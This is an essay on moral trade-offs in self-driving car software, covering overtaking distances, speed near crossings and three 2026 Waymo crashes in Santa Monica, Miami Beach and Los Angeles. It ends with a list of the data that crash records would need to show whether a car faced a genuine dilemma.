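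None of these overtakings is a dilemma, because the risk in each is tiny and the car can usually drop back for a few seconds until the lorry has gone. But suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists like this 100 million times a year. If its cars left 1.6 metres instead of 1.4, five fewer cyclists would be seriously injured each year, but four more passengers would be. No investigator could identify a crash in which a car had chosen between injuring a cyclist and injuring a passenger.

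Himmelreich, a philosopher who joined a group of engineers at Stanford, expected to discuss whose life a car should save, but the meetings were about how it should approach a pedestrian crossing. Any car going faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants cars to drive that slowly. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy", because an engineer who picks a speed for every car decides how much of children's safety to give up for mobility.

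Copying human drivers would not settle how driverless taxis should act, because human drivers can be racially biased. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and black pedestrians waited a third longer.

Some methods that work for small risks become doubtful when death is nearly certain, so Himmelreich goes a little too far in concluding that extreme situations are a distraction. In Goodall's example, the US transport department valued the prevention of one death at $9.4 million when it compared safety measures, but paying that sum would not give anyone the right to kill. Goodall suggests that the weight on a life should rise faster than the probability of death. If he is right, a planner cannot simply use the same calculation for small risks and for a crash that will certainly kill someone.

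### Three crashes from 2026

On 23 January an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the federal investigator, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite direction and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and the taxi had braked to under 6 mph when it hit her. She had minor injuries.

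By then the taxi had few options, with a queue of cars on its left and the girl running towards the kerb on its right. If it had time to steer into a stationary car at low speed, that would surely have been better than hitting a child, and the taxi had no passenger whose safety had to be weighed against hers. The case was therefore neither a dilemma nor a tie between equal harms.

The collision may have been an avoidable error. The taxi braked from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before it hit the pedestrian. Waymo says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy, but the comparison appears to assume that the human would also have arrived at 17 mph. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. Here it fell by at least 17² − 6²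 = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a taxi braking equally hard from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her.

This estimate is rough because the speeds are approximate, but 15 mph is a relevant comparison because a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the place where the taxi hit her. After that point the law treated 15 and 17 mph alike, and driving at the slower speed would have added about three and a half seconds over a 200-metre block. The software also had plenty of warning. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars, and asks whether the taxi showed appropriate caution. The investigators gave no probable cause in their March account.

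A crash in Miami Beach in July caused a much worse injury but involved even less choice. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report. A Waymo taxi slowed for a pedestrian and stopped when a car pulled out across the street. That car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck the front of the stationary taxi. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Stopping was probably the best the taxi could do, and any avoidable error was the other driver's.

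The third crash is a more useful comparison because a human driver came closer to having a choice. On 26 July, a car on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then collided with an oncoming Waymo taxi carrying two riders. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the pedestrian was pushing a cart across the street. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* adds that the car crossed the double yellow line and hit the taxi's front left side. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and both riders reported injuries.

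If the driver saw the pedestrian and the taxi in time, the options were to brake in lane or to swerve into the taxi. Minimising expected harm might favour swerving, since the taxi gave its riders some protection. The Stanford rule would require braking in lane, because the riders had no part in the conflict. But the car crossed the line only after hitting the pedestrian, so the swerve spared nobody and looks more like panic or loss of control than a decision. The published accounts do not include the car's speed or when the driver first saw the pedestrian, so it is impossible to tell whether the driver had a choice.

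### What the records would have to show

After a crash like the one on Venice Boulevard, investigators depend heavily on what the driver remembers. A driverless taxi could leave much better evidence, but the public reports contain little of it. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted parts of nearly all the crash descriptions they read, and a few descriptions completely. The reports also fail to record whether software or a person was in control immediately before the impact. To identify a dilemma, investigators would need at least the following:

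- when the software detected each person, and how confident it was
- every path the car could still physically take, including any that the planner rejected or never considered
- the predicted chance and severity of injury to each person on each path
- the weights in the cost function and the rule for breaking ties
- the car's speed and view of the road in the seconds before the emergency

The last item would show whether the car had caused its own predicament, as it may have done in Santa Monica. The others would let investigators rerun the decision. If only one path was open, the car had no choice, and if one path dominated the others, it was the right one to take. If two paths scored the same, the small-improvement test could show whether they were really tied.

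The interesting cases would be those in which different defensible weights ranked the paths differently. Investigators would still have to check whether the law allowed both paths, and then argue about whether one moral requirement overrode the other, which cannot be determined from any log.

They would also need records of near misses, because when a car has to risk one of two people's lives and happens to hit neither, its operator has no crash to report.
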